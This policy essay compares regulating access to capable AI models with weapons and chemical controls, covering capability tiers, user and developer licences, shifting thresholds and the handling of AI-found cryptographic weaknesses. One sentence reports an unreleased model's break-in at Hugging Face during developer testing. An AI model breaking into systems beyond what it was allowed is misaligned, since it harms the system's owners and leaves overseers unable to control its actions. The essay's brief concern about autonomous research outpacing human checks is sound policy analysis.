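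Özcan and colleagues deal only with the release of weights. Most models would stay open under their proposal. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without downloading the weights. Some future models might never be safe enough to open. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds, perhaps with a standing scientific board like the one that reviews new chemistry for the OPCW.

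The sandbox seems much safer than the restricted download. If 200 laboratories each had a copy of the weights and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing it, a leak within a year would be about 87 percent likely.

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt define differential access as shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The advantage may be brief, since Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, according to estimates they cite.

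They think the companies' own schemes focus too much on granting access. A hospital may have nobody who can use the model, and it can't shut down its machines for every patch. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the government to negotiate access to models, including cheaper ones, for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and to help these groups use them. Gun licensing has no equivalent, because no agency tries to get machine guns to more people.

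An AI driver's licence would attach to the user instead. In one version, anyone who wanted to use an advanced model would take an online course, pass a test and show identification. The course and test would take five to twelve hours, and there would be only one class of licence and no background check. AI companies would have to refuse customers without a licence.

A test can identify people who don't know enough, but not people who intend harm. Driving tests make sense because most crashes are accidents. Access tiers mainly address deliberate harm, and a terrorist can pass an exam on AI ethics. The course would also take a lot of time. If 200 million people each spent five hours on it, the total would be a billion hours, or about 500,000 working years. A course would be more useful for people whose mistakes could do serious damage, such as staff who let AI agents make payments for a bank.

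### Five capabilities, sorted

The table below sorts abilities rather than models, because one model can have all five. The lines are only an illustration. No government has adopted them, and testers would have to put numbers on words like "often" and "substantial" before a court could apply the lines.

| Capability | Threshold | Who may have it | Main conditions | Closest weapons rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
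| Ordinary writing and coding help | None, as long as users can't reach the restricted abilities below | Anyone | Ordinary terms of use | Weak hydrogen peroxide, which anyone in the EU may buy |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Regularly finds serious, unknown flaws in real programs | Anyone with an account on a hosted service | Monitoring for bulk searches of other people's code | Acetone in the EU, where shops sell freely but report suspicious purchases |
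| Building working attacks on others' systems | Often breaks into well-protected test networks without expert help | Vetted organisations and individuals | System owner's written consent, secure accounts, yearly renewal | US explosives permit |
| Designing viruses | Gives substantial help with designing a virus that could spread among people | Registered laboratories and individually approved staff | Approval of each project, and a ban on the most dangerous work | Select agent rules, with the smallpox ban above them |
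| Largely autonomous AI research | Does most of a research team's work with little supervision | Licensed developers | Notice before large training runs, outside inspectors, human approval of changes to safeguards | Licence to manufacture machine guns |

Ordinary help belongs in the open tier because an enormous number of people use it and most misuse does limited damage. A model that drafts business letters can also draft convincing letters from a fake bank, so someone more worried about fraud might want identity checks in this tier too. Checking the request would catch very little, since a fraudulent letter may look just like a real one. Police can already use fraud laws against the sender.

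Flaw-finding is harder to assign to a tier because "one's own software" is hard to define. Anyone may read the code of an open-source web server, and a request to check it could come from a volunteer who maintains it, a company that depends on it or an attacker. The table lists this ability as open to everyone because the people who need to fix software are so numerous and scattered that vetting would exclude many of them. A regulator who gave more weight to the hospitals that can't patch quickly could reasonably limit each new generation of models to vetted defenders for the first few months.

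Breaking into someone else's network without permission is already a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, so the licence would cover legitimate testers who need such tools. The table includes individuals because some skilled testers work alone, whereas Anthropic gives comparable access only to organisations. An electricity company might object that no outsider should be able to produce attacks on its control systems, and might want that part of the work to fall under the rules for viruses.

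Far fewer people should have access to virus design, because the expected harm depends on deaths per misuse as well as the chance of misuse. The threshold is limited to viruses that could spread among people so that it excludes most gene therapy, in which researchers alter viral shells that can't reproduce. A biologist who thinks laboratory skill is the real obstacle could point to the 2025 trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help, and argue for something closer to an explosives permit. Another might want to ban the ability altogether, because an approved scientist could send a finished design to anyone. The stricter rules seem wiser while the evidence is so thin, because a pandemic can't be undone and regulators can relax the rules later.

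Weapons law fits autonomous AI research worst. The main fears are that a system will improve its successors faster than people can check them, and that the company running it will gain too much power. Either could happen without a malicious customer, so background checks would do little. Some people would leave this ability out of the tiers, because faster research could also bring medical advances and better safety methods. Others would ban systems above a certain level for everyone, as Toh and Jain's capability ceiling would. University researchers might object to both licensing and a ban, since they may need to study such systems to tell the public what the companies are doing.

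### The developer has it first

A company must have a model before it can test whether the model can design viruses, so the developer's staff have the most dangerous version before anyone else, whatever tier the public version ends up in. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's critical cyber threshold, it planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

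The developer's own testing can cause harm too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in a report that it could have acted sooner to prevent its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. The unreleased model involved had no public customers, so even perfect customer vetting would not have prevented the break-in.

Weapons law deals with this by licensing manufacturers. A licensed American manufacturer can make new machine guns for police and the military, but must report each one to ATF by the end of the next business day. Even the ban on smallpox allows authorised holders. Two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, hold the known stocks under an international agreement.

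A gun factory decides to make a machine gun before it cuts any metal, but an AI developer may learn only after training a general model that it can hack into power stations. Developers would therefore need a manufacturing licence before starting a large training run, with computing power as a rough screen for which runs require one. Once tests showed a restricted ability, the developer would have a day to report it, and would then have to tighten security around the model's weights and limit which employees could use the model without safeguards.

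A complete ban, such as Toh and Jain's ceiling, is even harder to apply to developers, who might not know that a system is above the limit until they finish training it. The rule would have to make them stop at a warning sign below the ceiling, such as an unexpected jump in test results partway through training. This would sometimes stop a harmless project, but that may be justified for the most dangerous abilities.

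Licences can also protect the companies that hold them. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on his experience with the agency's more than three million radio licences. He found that they kept out competitors and enriched incumbents, while broadcasters gradually shed their duties to the public. Unlicensed stations still appeared, including one run from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. He prefers standards that cover everyone and address AI's effects, enforced by a new agency.

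His warning about competition is fair, but radio licences are scarce partly because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. An AI regulator could license every applicant who qualifies, as ATF does with explosives permits. Small firms could still struggle with the cost of inspections and secure buildings, which is a good reason to require a licence only for very large training runs or for models that testers find dangerous. The pirate problem is more serious. Licensing can stop a domestic company from publishing a dangerous model, but it can't stop a foreign developer outside the regulator's reach.

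### Lines that move

The legal test for a machine gun has lasted since 1934. Anthropic initially deemed its Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), but the public could use a model of that class about two months after the company announced the first one. A law that banned Mythos-class models in April would have been out of date by the summer.

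The line moved less than this suggests. In June Anthropic opened up the rest of the model but kept its exploit-writing behind safeguards, and in December ordinary customers still couldn't use Fable to write exploits. Rules based on abilities therefore last longer than rules based on models. In ten years few people will remember what Mythos was, but "writing working attacks on other people's systems" will probably still make sense as a legal category.

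Choosing a threshold remains difficult because models improve so quickly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report the UK government's assessment that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. If that pace continued, a law that took effect after 18 months would first apply to models about 23 times as capable as those that prompted it. At the earlier pace, they would be about five times as capable. Doubling measured capability doesn't necessarily double the harm, but at either pace, Congress probably shouldn't write test scores into a statute.

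Congress could define the harm in the statute and let a regulator update the tests and the conditions of access, as the European Commission updates the concentration limits for explosives precursors. The rules should differ by subject, since delaying access helps more against cyberattacks than against pandemics. A restriction on a cyber capability could lapse after six months unless the regulator published reasons to renew it, while a restriction on designing biological viruses could stay in place until the regulator showed that defenses had improved.

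The right response is less obvious when an open-weight model catches up. If anyone could download a model that matched Mythos at writing attacks, the ability would be as dangerous as before, but vetting would mostly delay defenders. The regulator should then relax the rules for defenders, even though the restriction would have failed.

### Findings that nobody can take back

Some dangerous AI outputs are ideas. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and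 decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The sensible line between the two cases is whether people already depend on what the attack would break.

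A company can close a customer's account or take a hosted model offline, but it can't take back a proof that a mathematician has already learned. Limits on quantity don't help either, because the finding might fit in an email. Secrecy also doesn't prevent someone else from making the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that another capable laboratory could too.

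Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer, makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, because mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies. Her company sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest, but the separate discoveries support her point.

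The NSA has leaned toward slowing the work down. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the agency's request. VandeHei was less sure that every company had paused, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

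The Reuters report also describes rules the NSA is considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit what commercial users could do. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is right to decide who sees such findings and calls encryption a "little bit of special case".

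Giving the NSA a first look is useful because the agency has the expertise to judge a finding and can warn the operators of sensitive systems. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could be tempted to keep a weakness secret and use it. A fixed deadline for telling the maintainers of the affected systems would reduce this risk. Requiring clearances is harder to defend as a general rule, because it would exclude many foreign and academic cryptographers who could help with repairs.

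Weapons law has few good models for restricting knowledge, apart from the Atomic Energy Act's limits on bomb design information. The smallpox ban covers possession of the virus, but scientists published its genome in the 1990s. That arrangement has worked partly because turning the genome into a virus takes a skilled laboratory. An attacker who learns of a mathematical weakness may need only a computer to exploit it, and AI could also make the laboratory steps easier.

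The more useful question about a dangerous finding is when to publish each part. The government and the companies have announced that the weaknesses exist and urged people to adopt the newer standards, while keeping the methods secret. This gives users a reason to switch without showing attackers how to exploit the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and small businesses will probably take longer, and switching can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, if the weaknesses let anyone read them. Delaying publication of the methods still helps, but outside experts can't check the warning properly until they see the mathematics.

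### Guns or chemicals as the model

American firearms law depends heavily on the type of item. This gives people clear notice of what is restricted and spares officials from guessing what a buyer intends. The approach suits AI poorly because the same model can draft letters and write cyberattacks.

Chemical control offers a better pattern for hosted models. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists of chemicals and quantity thresholds with the general-purpose criterion, so a factory can use a dangerous substance for ordinary work. Toh and Jain's rule, under which the highest axis decides the tier, would put phosgene in the top tier because it is so deadly. But the treaty gives phosgene the lightest controls of any listed chemical because industry needs it. Finding software flaws is a similar case in AI, since the ability is risky but defenders use it constantly. Designing a virus that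 spreads among people is closer to making nerve agent, since few people have a good reason to do it.

A company that hosts its AI model can also check purpose better than a chemical inspector can, because it can see what each customer asks for, while the inspector visits a plant only occasionally. If a customer claims to be testing one bank's network but asks for attacks on forty hospitals, the requests contradict the claim. The quantity requested can help identify this kind of misuse, but it helps much less with biological viruses, where a single good answer may be enough to cause harm.

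Rules based on who wants access and why have drawbacks. Applicants can lie, and someone has to store and sometimes read sensitive requests. Officials or company staff also get more discretion, which they can use to favor friends or reject people for no good reason. A short list of forbidden requests is easier to apply consistently, even if it blocks some innocent users. The best compromise is probably to keep a fixed list of dangerous abilities, grant access to them based on who the applicants are and what they intend to do, and give written reasons for every refusal.

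Open-weight models can't work this way, because nobody checks who downloads them or why. A developer who wanted to publish a model for writing and coding help would need to show that it couldn't substantially help someone design a dangerous virus, even after users removed its safeguards. One possible route is machine unlearning, a set of methods for erasing particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model. Özcan and colleagues consider it promising but immature, partly because researchers don't yet know whether erased abilities stay gone when someone trains the model further.
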